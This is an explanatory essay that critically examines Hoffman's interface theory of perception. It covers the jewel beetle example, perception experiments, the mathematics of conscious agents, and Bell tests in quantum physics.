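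If an organism can tolerate some harmless mistakes, the number of bits it needs stops growing as the world becomes more complex, because the added states include more "harmless synonyms", states it can confuse with little penalty. If the penalties for errors follow one common statistical distribution, an organism that accepts 1% of the average penalty from random guessing never needs more than about 6.6 bits, equivalent to roughly 100 equally common percepts, however many states there are.

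If every mistake carries some minimum penalty and the organism tries to keep its average penalty below that minimum, the number of bits it needs instead grows with the logarithm of the number of states. If the limit on the average is half the minimum penalty, each doubling of the number of states adds at least about half a bit. Marzen and DeDeo therefore predict that organisms in increasingly complex environments will end up barely able to make the least important distinctions.

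They assign the harm done by each perceptual error at random, so states that are harmless to confuse need not resemble each other in any other way. Their result supports the idea that selection groups states by their consequences, but error itself brings no advantage in their model. They assume that a perfect record of the environment would lead to no harm from error, and that organisms fall short of one only because storing information takes resources.

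### Distinctions without resemblance

Hoffman and his critics can agree on much of what these proofs show. Natural selection doesn't favor distinguishing between states that have the same consequences for everything an animal does. If different tasks depend on different distinctions, a single fixed mapping from the world to perception has to keep all of them to avoid mistakes. Extra distinctions do no harm if they use no additional resources, but if they use a lot, an animal may do better without them.

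The remaining dispute is over how much of the world's structure human percepts preserve. Dalla Riva calls a map fully veridical if it gives every state its own percept, no matter which percept each state gets. The wading bird could see the four depths as red, yellow, green and blue in any of 24 arrangements, all with zero risk. If the colours have an order, only two arrangements match the order of the depths, one from shallow to deep and one from deep to shallow. By the standard of *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, the other 22 are strict interfaces, not veridical maps, even though they keep every distinction.

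Whether the order of the colours matters depends on what the percepts represent. Prakash, Fields and colleagues deny that one has to know this to judge whether perception is veridical. They compare perception to an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver detect a corrupted message without knowing what it means. But this works only because the code specifies in advance which messages are valid. Nothing similar determines whether seeing red at depth 1 and blue at depth 2 represents one depth as greater than the other.

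An ordered map could have an advantage if perception were noisy. A bird that sometimes confused neighbouring colours would lose least if those colours stood for depths with similar payoffs. Dalla Riva's model has no such noise, since each state always produces the same percept. Even with noise, the colours would not have to resemble depth, as long as the colours the bird confused stood for depths it could mix up with little loss.

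## Observations of animal and human perception

Simulations and proofs show what natural selection would favour under chosen conditions. For evidence from a real animal, Hoffman often cites an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with beer bottles.

### The jewel beetle

In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were in Dongara, Western Australia, watching male jewel beetles fly a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, they saw males land on a discarded beer bottle and try to mate with it. The bottle was short and brown, and its surface was shiny and dimpled like the females' wing cases.

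Gwynne and Rentz then ran a small experiment with four stubby beer bottles, placed side by side on open ground. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) recounts the results from their published note. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males in all mounted the bottles, and none left until the entomologists removed them. Gwynne and Rentz also found one male that held on to his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

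In a 2009 book chapter, Hoffman describes the bottle as a supernormal stimulus, one that triggers a stronger response than the natural object does. He thinks its size attracts the males. If so, they follow a rule that bigger is better rather than estimating what fertile females are really like, and this rule worked well until people began discarding bottles. Herring gull chicks seem to use a similar rule. They peck at a red spot near the tip of a parent's bill to get food, and they respond even more strongly to an artificial bill that is longer and thinner than a real one and has a more conspicuous spot. Hoffman and colleagues add the example of dragonflies, which find water by the polarised light it reflects and so sometimes lay their eggs on oil slicks and shiny tombstones.

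Hoffman also wrote that the bottles brought the beetle to the brink of extinction, and he and his colleagues repeated this in 2015, citing the note by Gwynne and Rentz. But Gwynne and Rentz concluded only that bottles could interfere with mating, and the size of a population can't be inferred from six males on a few bottles. The beetle's species is also uncertain. In *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879*, Bellamy and Weir (2008) split what entomologists had treated as one species into two, and National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences* says the name of the species in the experiment is debated.

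The males respond to bottles as if the bottles were females, but this may not be a failure of perception. Gwynne and Rentz observed only the males' behavior, so they could not see how the bottles looked to the beetles. If males prefer whatever is biggest, they may correctly perceive that a bottle is bigger than a female and err only in preferring it. Jonathan Cohen, who rejects Hoffman's definition of veridical perception, suggests that the beetle accurately perceives a glossy, dimpled, brown surface.

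The beetle is also an odd example of perception that follows payoffs, since mating with a bottle produces no offspring. It better illustrates a simple cue that matched payoffs in one environment and stopped matching them when the environment changed. In *Probing the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) allow that more veridical perceptions might have helped the beetle cope with the change. They call for careful study of rapidly changing environments, but predict that veridical perception will still lose wherever payoffs are not monotonic.

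A realist could accept everything Hoffman infers about the beetle and still think people see accurately. David Marr, a pioneer of the computational study of vision, thought that a frog detects only small, moving black spots of about the right size, not flies. But he thought that people work out the real properties of the surfaces around them.

### Comparing one interface with another

One objection is that we can call the beetle's behaviour a mistake only because we know the object is a bottle. The example therefore seems to assume that humans, at least, see what is really there.

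Hoffman replies that we are comparing the beetle's percept with our own, which belongs to a different interface, and not with objective reality. In his view, the male beetle sees a female where humans see a bottle, and our percept happens to indicate that mating would be useless, while the beetle's does not. Hoffman expects that flaws in our own perception keep us from noticing other flaws in animals' perceptions, and that some of our flaws might be obvious to another species.

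This reply makes the example consistent with Hoffman's theory but weaker evidence for it. The example then shows only that human percepts keep a distinction that the beetle's behaviour ignores. A realist can explain this by saying that people perceive more of the object's real properties, and the example doesn't favour Hoffman's explanation over that one.

In Scientific American's *Did Humans Evolve to See Things as They Really Are?*, Michael Shermer uses the beetle example against Hoffman. He argues that a supernormal stimulus works only because the senses portray normal stimuli accurately. But a male beetle needs only a cue that usually accompanies females, and that cue can be quite crude.

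### Hills that look too steep

The best evidence about human perception comes from experiments that compare people's judgements with physical measurements. People consistently misjudge slopes. In one experiment, from *Choosing efficient actions*, 26 students stood at the foot of a hill measured at 26 degrees and adjusted an angle on a disk to match its slope. *Things are looking (farther) up* reports that people in studies of hills usually overestimate the slope by 5 to 25 degrees.

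Part of the error may come from misjudging the direction of one's own gaze. The same article describes an experiment in which Durgin and Li had people stand in an open field, look at targets at angles from 4 to 45 degrees, and say how steeply they were looking. Their estimates rose by about 1.5 degrees for each real degree, so a gaze of 30 degrees seemed like about 45. In a task without numbers, people who tried to find the midpoint between horizontal and vertical chose about 31 degrees on average instead of 45. The two results are consistent, so the error is probably not just a poor grasp of what a degree is.

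Hoffman's theory would gain support if hills looked steeper to people who need more energy to climb them. Linkenauger and Readman (2020), in *Influence of Perceptual-Motor Calibration on the Perception of Geographical Slope*, tested this in virtual reality. They changed how fast the scene moved past people walking at a constant speed, so some learned to expect a lot of walking for little progress. This affected their later estimates of slopes, although their physical condition was the same.

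But people's estimates of a hill's slope can change even when the hill looks the same to them. Dean, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Do Individual Differences and Aging Effects in the Estimation of Geographical Slant*, analysed 106 people's estimates of a hill's slope. Fitness made a difference only among those who reported no experience of judging slopes, which suggests that fitness affected their reasoning more than their vision. Older people, who might be expected to find climbing harder, gave lower and more accurate estimates.

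Whatever causes people to exaggerate slopes, they give larger estimates for larger angles, so their percepts of slope seem to preserve order even though the amounts are wrong. The error counts against exact resemblance, but it does not support a strict interface, which would have to lose the order too.

### Walking with closed eyes

People do much better when they judge distance by walking. In a blind-walking experiment, a person looks at a target on the ground, closes their eyes, and walks to where they think it is. *Methods for measuring egocentric distance perception in visual modality* describes the original version, in which people looked at the target for five seconds and then tried to put a foot on its centre. They had to keep their eyes closed until the experimenter had marked the spot and moved the target.

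According to *Distance Estimation in Virtual Reality*, several studies in real surroundings found no systematic error for targets from 1 or 2 metres to 20 or 25 metres away. Others found that people stopped slightly short. In virtual reality, people walked on average 74% of the correct distance, though they come closer with recent headsets.

The measured accuracy of distance perception also depends on how people respond. *Horizontal and Vertical Distance Perception in Altered Gravity* notes that people usually underestimate distances beyond 3 metres when they state them in metres or feet. Researchers disagree about whether walking and spoken responses rely on the same internal representation of distance. If they do, the spoken error may come from converting an accurate perception into units. If they rely on different representations, there may be no single answer to how accurately people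 perceive distance.

Accurate walking is good evidence that people have reliable information about how far they need to go. But it does not count against Hoffman, because a useful interface would also have to get people to the target.

### Three-dimensional shape

Zygmunt Pizlo, a vision scientist who studies shape perception, argues in *Philosophizing cannot substitute for experimentation* (2015), a commentary on Hoffman and colleagues, that researchers can test whether perception is veridical, and that experiments have already shown it is for three-dimensional shape. He therefore thinks the interface theory is wrong about shape, but leaves open how well it applies to other kinds of perception.

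*Monocular reconstruction of shapes of natural objects from orthographic and perspective images* explains that the visual system can recover a single solid shape from a flat image only by making assumptions. Pizlo thinks the most important assumption is that objects are symmetrical, which most animals and many artefacts roughly are. He claims that people who use this assumption always recover the correct shape. People see even a chair with a broken leg correctly, as a symmetrical object with one broken part.

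*The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception* describes an experiment in which three people judged whether two shapes were the same or different. If they relied on symmetry, they should have done better with symmetrical shapes whether they used one eye or both. With symmetrical polyhedra (solids with flat faces), they reliably did better than chance even with one eye, which gives much less information about depth than two. But this does not show that they saw the shapes accurately, because someone who saw every object stretched by the same amount could still tell which ones matched.

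A more direct test is to have people adjust one object until its shape matches another's. *Bilateral Symmetry Has No Effect on Stereoscopic Shape Judgments* criticises an experiment of this kind in which the adjustable object rotated and the correct setting was always the most compact shape. People could therefore have scored well by making the shape as compact as possible, without correctly seeing the object they were meant to match. Other researchers later obtained the same results even after removing that object.

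*Are Mirror-Symmetric Objects of Special Importance for 3D Shape Perception?* rejects the claim that people see complex symmetrical objects as they really are. It also argues that Sawada and Pizlo define shape as whatever their model can compute, which lets them dismiss results that don't fit. But *Current status of mathematical foundations of the Gestalt concepts in psychophysics*, from 2026, still maintains that the perceived shape of a chair is identical or nearly identical to its actual shape. Pizlo's "always" therefore goes beyond the evidence, though nobody in this dispute doubts that people can tell many shapes apart.

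Assumptions about regular shapes can also mislead. *Amodal Volume Completion and the Thin Building Illusion* reports an experiment with a triangular pillar. Depending on the viewing position, it looked like a thin sheet or a block with a square or rectangular cross-section. At all but one position, the great majority of people's drawings showed some kind of rectangle. The pillar still looked rectangular to people who knew it was triangular. If seeing shapes correctly depends on assumptions, it also depends on whether those assumptions are true of the objects being viewed.

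### Colour

Colour has no simple physical counterpart. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same, as can two surfaces that reflect light differently. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. For example, a screen can mix red and green light to produce a yellow that matches light of a single wavelength. The human eye has only three types of receptor for colour vision, so any two lights that have the same effect on each type look alike.

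The philosopher C. L. Hardin argues that colours don't belong to objects. He adds that animals with different receptors probably see different colours, and that nobody has justified treating any particular lighting and observer as the ones that reveal an object's true colour. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert hold instead that colour is part of the objective world. Many vision scientists agree with Hardin about colour but think that shape is real.

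Payoffs can affect how finely people distinguish colours. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2013 dissertation by Brian Marion, who gave people a greater reward for telling shades of blue apart than for telling shades of red apart. They improved more with the blues, although the exposure and the task were otherwise the same. This supports the claim that perception is tuned to what matters to the perceiver. But the reward made people better at detecting real differences, so the result does not show that payoffs work against accuracy.

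On the usual view of colour, nothing in objective reality is red, and reality merely causes us to see red. Hoffman and colleagues see no reason why the same should not be true of everything else we perceive, including fire engines and space-time. A realist can answer that shape differs from colour because a person can check that a coin is round by looking at it, feeling its edge or measuring it, but can detect its colour only by sight.

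### Agreement between senses and instruments

All the experiments on slope, distance and shape compare people's answers with measurements. Hoffman and colleagues accept Pizlo's results about symmetry as good science, but deny that the results show perception is veridical. An experimenter who measures a hill has to read the instrument, and describes the result in the same three-dimensional terms that people use to see the hill. In their view, the experiment therefore compares two descriptions within the human interface, and can show that the descriptions agree but not that either matches objective reality.

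Barton Anderson proposed defining veridical perception as agreement between different observations. Hoffman and colleagues reply that such agreement is coherence, and that "veridical" should keep its usual meaning of matching the world.

To illustrate the problem, Hoffman's 2009 chapter describes a robot that works out shapes by assuming that many objects are rigid. Its makers check the assumption by sending the robot out to look, and it reports many rigid objects. Hoffman thinks people make the same mistake when they use measurements to confirm the assumptions of human vision. He argues that other senses, other observers and scientific instruments don't help, because they have built-in assumptions too.

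The robot's report has a little more value than he suggests. Hoffman and colleagues mention a theorem by Shimon Ullman that uses three images of four points to determine whether the points could belong to a rigid moving object. Points that moved at random would almost always fail this test, so a robot that used it could discover that its assumption was wrong. Finding many rigid objects would be some evidence that the assumption was right. But the robot could not discover whether anything outside its images is three-dimensional.

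When perception and measuring instruments agree, realists think the best explanation is a common external cause. Suppose a person walks 12 metres with closed eyes to reach a target, and a tape measure and a laser device also give 12 metres. Someone then moves the target, and all three results change to 18. Shared assumptions might explain why all three results are distances, but they can't explain the change from 12 to 18, because the assumptions stayed the same. Something outside the person and the instruments must have changed and affected all of them.

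Hoffman can accept this, since he believes an objective reality affects our percepts. He denies only that the common cause has to be spatial. In a driving game, the speedometer, the map and the lap times agree because one program controls them all, although there is no road inside the computer. The physicist Seth Lloyd has proposed that space-time arises from a network of quantum computations. Hoffman and colleagues mention this proposal as an example of what a non-spatial cause could be like, but they don't endorse it.

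Agreement still gives realism some support. If space is real, sight, touch and tape measures should agree about distances. The interface theory allows them to agree, but Hoffman and colleagues say it does not guarantee any specific relationship between the probabilities of percepts and those of events in the world. They could add that natural selection would favour agreement between sight and touch, because an animal whose senses conflicted would keep missing its food, but that reason does not extend to laser devices, which selection did not shape. Gary Lupyan makes a similar point in the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory*. People have measured the speed of light and found planets around other stars, he notes, which goes far beyond anything selection could have prepared them for. He concludes that our perceptions may be "true enough".

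Hoffman and colleagues reply that instruments extend the human interface, since people design them and interpret their results in spatial terms. That explains why the laser device's reading is in metres, but not why the reading is 18.

However, agreement supports at most the structural claim that whatever causes the measurements must vary in a way that corresponds to distance. Shimon Edelman defends a similar view, that perception can be truthful about relations even if it is not truthful about objects. Hoffman and colleagues reply that perceptual strategies that preserve relations were outcompeted in their evolutionary games, but those games did not test spatial relations. They also cite Bell tests, experiments on pairs of quantum particles, as evidence that physical objects have no definite properties when nobody observes them.

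## Conscious agents as a mathematical model

Conscious realism is Hoffman's account of the reality he thinks perception hides, and he and his colleagues have tried to make it precise enough to prove theorems about. *Objects of consciousness* (Hoffman and Prakash, 2014) follows Alan Turing's approach to computation. Turing defined computation by describing a very simple imaginary machine, and he and others conjectured that such a machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Hoffman and Prakash define an equally simple conscious agent and conjecture that systems of these agents can represent every property of consciousness.

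### The parts of an agent

A conscious agent perceives, decides and acts. In the 2014 definition it has six parts:

- *X*, the experiences it can have
- *G*, the actions it can take
- *P*, the probability of each experience for each state of the world
- *D*, the probability of each action for each experience
- *A*, the probability of each resulting state of the world for each action
- *N*, a counter that goes up by one with every round of perceiving, deciding and acting

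*P*, *D* and *A* are Markovian kernels, which are tables of probabilities in which each row adds up to 1. *P* is the perceptual map from the earlier sections, except that one state of the world can now lead to different experiences.

*P* and *A* both refer to the world, *W*, but *W* is not one of the six parts. Hoffman and Prakash first let it be any set of states that can have probabilities. If those states were physical, the theory would include both minds and matter, so they add conscious realism as a separate hypothesis. In *Fusions of Consciousness* (2023), Hoffman, Prakash and Prentner build this hypothesis into the definition. They replace the counter with *W* as the sixth part and assume that *W* is a network of conscious agents that includes the agent itself. Acting then means influencing what other agents experience.

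The definition doesn't require an agent to have goals, a memory or a self. Its experiences don't need to have any order, though they may have one, as when orange looks closer to red than green does. Hoffman and his colleagues hope to build the missing features out of networks of agents, which can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. *Conscious agent networks* (Fields, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) uses such networks to represent processes of perception and thought.

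### A worked example

The 2023 paper illustrates a kernel with a table that links two experiences, red and green, to three actions. This table is the agent's decision kernel, *D*.

| Experience | Action *a* | Action *b* | Action *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An agent that sees red chooses action *c* 60% of the time. We also need an action kernel and a perception kernel to find out what it will see next. Suppose the network has two states. Action *a* always leads to state 1, action *c* always leads to state 2, and action *b* leads to either state with equal probability. In state 1 the agent sees red 80% of the time and green 20% of the time. In state 2 it always sees green.

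If the agent now sees red, the network moves to state 1 with probability 0.1 + (0.3 × 0.5), or 0.25, and the agent sees red again with probability 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. If the agent sees green, the network moves to state 1 with probability 0.6, and the agent sees red next with probability 0.48. Multiplying the three tables as matrices gives all these results at once. Hoffman and colleagues call the product the qualia kernel, *Q* = *DAP*, after "qualia", the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience.

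| Experience now | Red next | Green next |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Green | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Hoffman and Prakash interpret the probabilities in *D* as free choices. They think these probabilities reflect real indeterminism in nature, but they are inclined to treat those in *P* and *A* as measures of ignorance. The calculation is the same under either interpretation.

The example also shows that, under the definition, the network's new state depends on what the agent does but not on the network's previous state, so what the other agents were doing beforehand makes no difference. That is odd for a world made of agents with experiences of their own. One can avoid this by tracking the whole network, as Hoffman and Prakash do for two agents, but then a table of one agent's experiences will usually not be enough to predict what that agent experiences next.

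### Joining two agents

If small conscious agents are the basic constituents of reality, they must combine to form larger ones such as human beings. Philosophers call the difficulty of explaining this the combination problem. William James thought such combination was impossible. In 1890 he imagined twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence, and argued that however closely they stand together, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

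Hoffman and Prakash divide the combination problem into two parts. The first is how experiences combine, as when the tastes of garlic, basil and tomato become the taste of a pasta sauce. The second is how several subjects, each with its own point of view, could become one. The philosopher Sam Coleman considers the first difficult and the second hopeless, because each point of view excludes the others.

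Hoffman and Prakash answer with a theorem that two joined conscious agents form a new conscious agent. Two agents are joined when each one's actions are the other's perceptions. The pair's possible experiences are all the combinations of one experience from each agent, and its actions are paired in the same way. Multiplying the two agents' probabilities gives the pair's kernels, so the pair meets the full definition of a conscious agent. If one agent sees only brightness and the other only hue, the new agent can see hues of varying brightness. The original agents continue to exist inside it.

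They also prove a theorem for one-way connections, where the first agent affects the second but not the reverse. They have in mind stages of vision. For example, one agent works out how points move across an image and passes the result to another, which works out the solid shape. The combined agent has the experiences of the first agent and the actions of the second. The second agent's experiences influence the combined agent's decisions but are not among its experiences.

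Both proofs are correct, but they show only that the combination fits the definition. James's twelve men also fit it, because their twelve thoughts can count as one composite experience and their twelve movements as one composite action. James would reply that still no one thinks the whole sentence. Concluding that someone does requires assuming that whatever fits the definition is a subject, which he denied.

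Hoffman and Prakash consider a related objection, that multiplying two agents' decision probabilities describes two agents who decide separately. They agree that this is true at the start, but argue that the agents' decisions become less and less independent as the agents interact, and that in the long run the pair has a single decision kernel that in general does not split into two.

Their mathematics does not support this. Repeatedly applying a product of two independent kernels gives another product of two independent kernels. The full model of the interaction has the same limitation. Suppose each agent has two possible experiences and two possible actions, written 0 and 1, and every kernel copies its input. The state of the pair is four digits, for the first agent's experience and action and then the second's. Starting from 0001, the pair goes to 1000, 0100, 0010 and back to 0001. At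 each step, every digit moves one place to the right, with the last moving to the front, and no digit affects another. The digits also don't affect each other when the kernels are random, so if the two agents start in a definite state, their decisions at any one moment remain statistically independent. Larger networks can behave differently, because an agent with two neighbours can base one decision on both.

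### Fusing two agents

In *Fusions of Consciousness*, Hoffman and colleagues add a process in which agents become simpler. Their example starts with one agent that can experience only red and another that can experience only green. If the agents don't interact, each colour is always followed by itself. If they do interact, each colour has some probability of leading to the other, as in the table for *Q* above.

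Multiplying *Q* by itself gives the probabilities for two steps ahead. The agent will then see red with probability 0.424 if it sees red now, and 0.346 if it sees green now. Four steps ahead, the probabilities are 0.379 and 0.373. Both approach 0.375, so in the long run the agent sees red three eighths of the time, whatever it saw first.

When the two rows become identical, the table's rank, which is its number of independent rows, drops from 2 to 1. Hoffman and colleagues interpret this drop as the fusion of the pair into a single agent with one new experience, a particular blend of red and green. The possible blends of these two experiences lie along a line from pure red to pure green. Blends of three experiences fill a triangle, and blends of *n* experiences fill a shape with *n* − 1 dimensions.

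Raising *Q* to higher powers, however, describes the same process at longer intervals and does not change the agents. Someone who checked on this agent every hundredth step would find that the last colour they saw didn't help predict the next, but red would still turn to green 80% of the time from one step to the next. The agent still has a single colour at each step, just as each day in a town where it rains on three days out of eight is either rainy or sunny rather than a blend of the two.

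The mathematics also doesn't determine what the new experience would be like, because it specifies only the proportions of the mix. For example, equal amounts of red and green look yellow when mixed as light but brownish when mixed as paint.

How the two agents combine before they fuse is a further problem. Hoffman and colleagues use the rule from 2014, which pairs the experiences of one agent with those of the other. One red and one green make only one pair, red together with green. But the table for *Q* has two rows, because red and green are treated there as alternatives that follow each other in time. Only the pairing resembles tasting garlic and basil in the same sauce. Hoffman and colleagues also take it as an axiom that two agents can combine with any probabilities of switching between their experiences. They conjecture that every such set of probabilities has a network that would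 produce it.

Since any collection of agents counts as an agent, Hoffman and his colleagues conclude that there is ultimately only one. This brings Hoffman close to Kastrup, but Hoffman's group thinks a theory has to start from the small agents, because they can combine in endless ways.

### Traces

*Traces of Consciousness* (2024), a preprint by Hoffman's group, approaches the problem from the other end, by taking a large agent and considering only some of its experiences. Suppose an agent sees red, green and blue with these probabilities:

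| Experience now | Red next | Green next | Blue next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Green | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Blue | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

An observer who ignores blue sees only a sequence of reds and greens. Red leads to blue half the time, and from blue the agent is equally likely to go to red or green. After red, the observer therefore sees red again with probability 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.55. By the same reasoning, the observer sees red after green with probability 0.6. The table for red and green alone is a trace of the larger one. It preserves the long-run ratio of the two colors, so both the agent and the observer see four reds for every three greens.

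In this theory, one agent observes another when its qualia kernel is a trace of the other's, so every observer is part of what it observes. The preprint presents traces as a formal account of how minds combine and how a larger mind can contain smaller ones. It quotes the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, who in 1906 compared separate minds to islands that are peaks of one submerged mountain chain.

The trace clearly defines a partial view, but it doesn't show which partial views belong to a subject. Every selection of an agent's experiences has a trace, so an agent with three experiences has seven traces, counting its own complete table, and an agent with twenty has more than a million. A theory of subjects would have to explain which of these, if any, are separate points of view.

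Combining small observers into a large one is harder still, because the small ones do not determine what the large one is. Suppose one agent repeatedly sees red, then green, then blue, and another sees the colours in the opposite order. For either agent, an observer who ignores any one colour sees the other two alternate. The two agents therefore have the same traces for all three pairs of colours, even though their sequences of experience differ. The Trace Institute's *Whitepaper*, an undated draft of the current version of the group's theory, acknowledges that any trace could come from infinitely many larger kernels.

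In the draft, an agent is only a set of experiences, a kernel *Q* and a counter. The definition no longer includes actions or states of the world, because the group is now more cautious about dividing *Q* into a part inside the agent and a part outside it. That seems wise, since many different sets of decision, action and perception kernels multiply to the same *Q*. But without the decision kernel *D*, the definition no longer covers choice, and the draft leaves open whether its probabilities represent free will or mere unpredictability. Its list of open questions also includes what makes a human self and what makes experience unified. The join theorems and fusion were supposed to answer similar questions.

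### A thermostat with the same numbers

The mathematics does not require the elements of *X* to be experiences. In the worked example, red could instead be a thermometer reading of "cold" and green a reading of "warm". The three actions could be turning a heater off, setting it to low and setting it to high, and the two states of the network could be a cool room and a warm room. All the kernels, including *Q*, would stay the same, but the model would now describe a rather erratic thermostat. It would set the heater to high 60% of the time when the reading is cold and 20% when it is warm. In a cool room, the thermometer would wrongly read "warm" one time in five.

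Hoffman and Prakash reply that a definition can fit both conscious and unconscious things, just as the same whole numbers can count apples and oranges. This is a good defence of using the mathematics, but arithmetic doesn't explain what makes something an apple. Similarly, the fact that kernels can describe experiences is no evidence that reality consists of experiences.

The reply also makes their answer to James harder to defend. They argued that two joined agents make a new subject because the combination fits the definition. By that reasoning, the thermostat is a subject too. If it isn't, fitting the definition isn't enough, and the theorems do not show that a new subject exists. Hoffman could accept conscious thermostats, but he denies that the objects we see are themselves conscious.

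### Which experience goes with which state

If we swap red and green throughout the example, every calculation works as before. The model therefore gives no reason why one row of the table should be the experience of red rather than green, or the smell of garlic. This is clearest for the simplest agents, which have one experience each. Their qualia kernels are all the same, a single entry with the value 1, yet Hoffman and colleagues assign each agent a different experience. They suggest that the qualia kernel might account for what an experience is like, but identical kernels cannot account for different experiences.

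This is Hoffman's own complaint about physicalist theories. By the same standard, he and his colleagues have explained no specific experience either.

They respond that any theory may have to assume experience. If so, they argue, it is better to assume experience alone and derive space, time and matter from it than to assume both experience and matter. That strategy is reasonable, but it means the theory is no longer meant to explain why red looks the way it does, and its success depends on whether physics can be derived from it.

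### The model and the mind

Peter Lloyd, a computer scientist who also thinks that reality is mental, objects in *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* (2020) that Hoffman uses "conscious agent" both for a mind and for its mathematical description. Hoffman writes that a conscious agent perceives, decides and acts, which only a mind can do, but also that it contains measurable sets, which only a mathematical object can do. Lloyd proposes calling the mind an actual agent and the description a model agent.

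The distinction matters because a modeller can give a model agent any convenient structure. For example, a modeller can define a relation called "above" between two elements of *X*, but this does not explain why a person sees a blue patch above a green one. Lloyd thinks that whatever produces the spatial arrangement of experience must operate in the actual agent.

Hoffman agrees that the model and consciousness are different. Lloyd quotes him as writing that the model "is not, and cannot create, consciousness". Hoffman and Prakash had made the same point by noting that a mathematical model of a hurricane doesn't produce rain. A model can still reveal the structure of what it describes.

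Hoffman and colleagues do not mean that the equations are conscious, but they sometimes treat a feature of the model as a feature of the mind. A probability model of experience includes a list of the groups of experiences that can have a probability, which are called events. In 2023 they interpreted this list as the agent's own concept of what it can experience, and they allowed it to be much shorter than the list of all possible groups. If seeing red is not on the list, the model cannot assign it a probability, so on their interpretation an agent without a concept of red would have no definite chance of seeing it. This is a strong psychological claim to base on a technical device for assigning probabilities.

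### What the theory leaves unexplained

Lloyd also notes that Hoffman does not explain why the kernels have the probabilities they do, or what makes an agent move from one experience to the next. Lloyd does not consider this fatal, because Turing never explained what moved the tape in his imaginary machine, and the machine was still very useful.

*Traces of Consciousness* goes further and lists what the theory assumes without explaining: what makes experiences possible, what makes choices possible, and what determines which experience an agent has now. According to the preprint, every scientific theory has unexplained assumptions, because a deeper theory that explained them would have its own.

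Every theory starts from something it does not explain, but some starting points rule out more than others. Newton did not explain why masses attract each other, but his law of gravitation specified how strongly, so observations could have contradicted it. The definition of a conscious agent allows any set of experiences and any probabilities. A large enough network of agents can imitate any process that a computer can simulate, including one that involves no experience. So it is hard to see what could count as a counterexample to the conjecture that agents can represent every property of consciousness. The preprint accepts that a theory of this kind would deserve little credit if it could not explain any specific physical process, and it looks for tests in particle-collision experiments.

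## Evidence from physics about space, time and objects

Hoffman and Kastrup both cite quantum experiments as evidence that physical objects have no definite properties until someone observes them. Hoffman also cites physicists who think space-time arises from something more fundamental, and he has tried to derive particles from the dynamics of conscious agents.

### How a Bell test works

A Bell test, named after the physicist John Bell, compares measurements on pairs of particles that come from one source and fly apart. In a common version, the particles are photons, and each reaches a station with a polarising filter.

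1. Each station picks one of two filter angles at random. The first station's angles are *a* and *a′*, and the second's are *b* and *b′*.
2. Each station records +1 or −1, depending on which way the photon leaves the filter.
3. After many pairs, the experimenters take each combination of angles, multiply the two results for every pair and average the products. This average, *E*, is 1 if the results always match and −1 if they never do.
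4. They combine the four averages into one number:

*S* = *E*(*a*, *b*) + *E*(*a*, *b′*) + *E*(*a′*, *b*) − *E*(*a′*, *b′*)

Suppose every photon leaves the source with a definite result for each angle at which it might be measured. The first photon has the results *A* and *A′*, the second has *B* and *B′*, and each result is +1 or −1. For a single pair, the sum is then *A*(*B* + *B′*) + *A′*(*B* − *B′*). Since *B* and *B′* are either equal or opposite, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. Every pair contributes 2 or −2, so the average cannot exceed 2.

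Quantum theory predicts a higher value for photons in a suitable shared state. If *a* and *a′* are 0° and 45°, and *b* and *b′* are 22.5° and −22.5°, the first three averages are each about 0.71 and the fourth is about −0.71. So *S* is about 2.83, the most that quantum theory allows.

Experiments agree with quantum theory. In 2015 Bas Hensen and colleagues measured the spins of electrons 1.3 kilometres apart and found *S* to be about 2.4. The distance was too great for light to carry one station's choice of measurement to the other before the other had finished measuring.

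### What the result rules out

Deriving the limit of 2 requires assuming that nothing at one station influences the result at the other, and that whatever links the two results was already present in the particles or their shared past. It also requires assuming that the choice of angles is independent of the particles' properties, and that each measurement has a single outcome. A value above 2 shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one.

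Several interpretations of quantum theory drop one assumption and keep a world that exists whether or not anyone observes it.

| Interpretation | What exists unobserved | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Bohmian mechanics | Particles with definite positions, guided by a wave | No influence between distant stations |
| Objective collapse | A wave function that collapses by itself | No influence between distant stations |
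| Many-worlds | A wave function that never collapses | One outcome per measurement |

Hoffman and colleagues write in *Fusions of Consciousness* that objects do not exist when nobody observes them, and that this fits the finding that "local realism" is false. But Bohmian mechanics is realist and non-local, so it is also consistent with that finding. The paper also cites a 2007 experiment on non-local realism by Gröblacher and colleagues, as does Kastrup. That experiment ruled out a class of theories in which each photon has a definite polarisation, but not Bohmian mechanics, which makes the same predictions as standard quantum theory.

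Hoffman's group prefers QBism, an interpretation in which a quantum state expresses an agent's expectations about what it will observe. QBism has no theory of what an agent is, and *Traces of Consciousness* proposes conscious agents to supply one. The preprint also quotes the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Asher Peres, who thought that an instrument or an automaton could do everything quantum theory requires of an observer. It replies that an instrument must still turn several possible outcomes into one, which the basic equation of quantum theory does not do. This measurement problem is real, but all three interpretations in the table address it without invoking minds.

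### Kastrup and contextuality

Kastrup's argument draws on a related result called contextuality. Quantum theory describes a three-by-three grid of measurements on a pair of particles. Each measurement gives +1 or −1, and an experimenter can make all three measurements in any row or column together. The theory predicts that the three results multiply to +1 in every row and in the first two columns, but to −1 in the last column. No nine fixed numbers can fit this pattern, because the product of all nine would be +1 when calculated by rows and −1 when calculated by columns.

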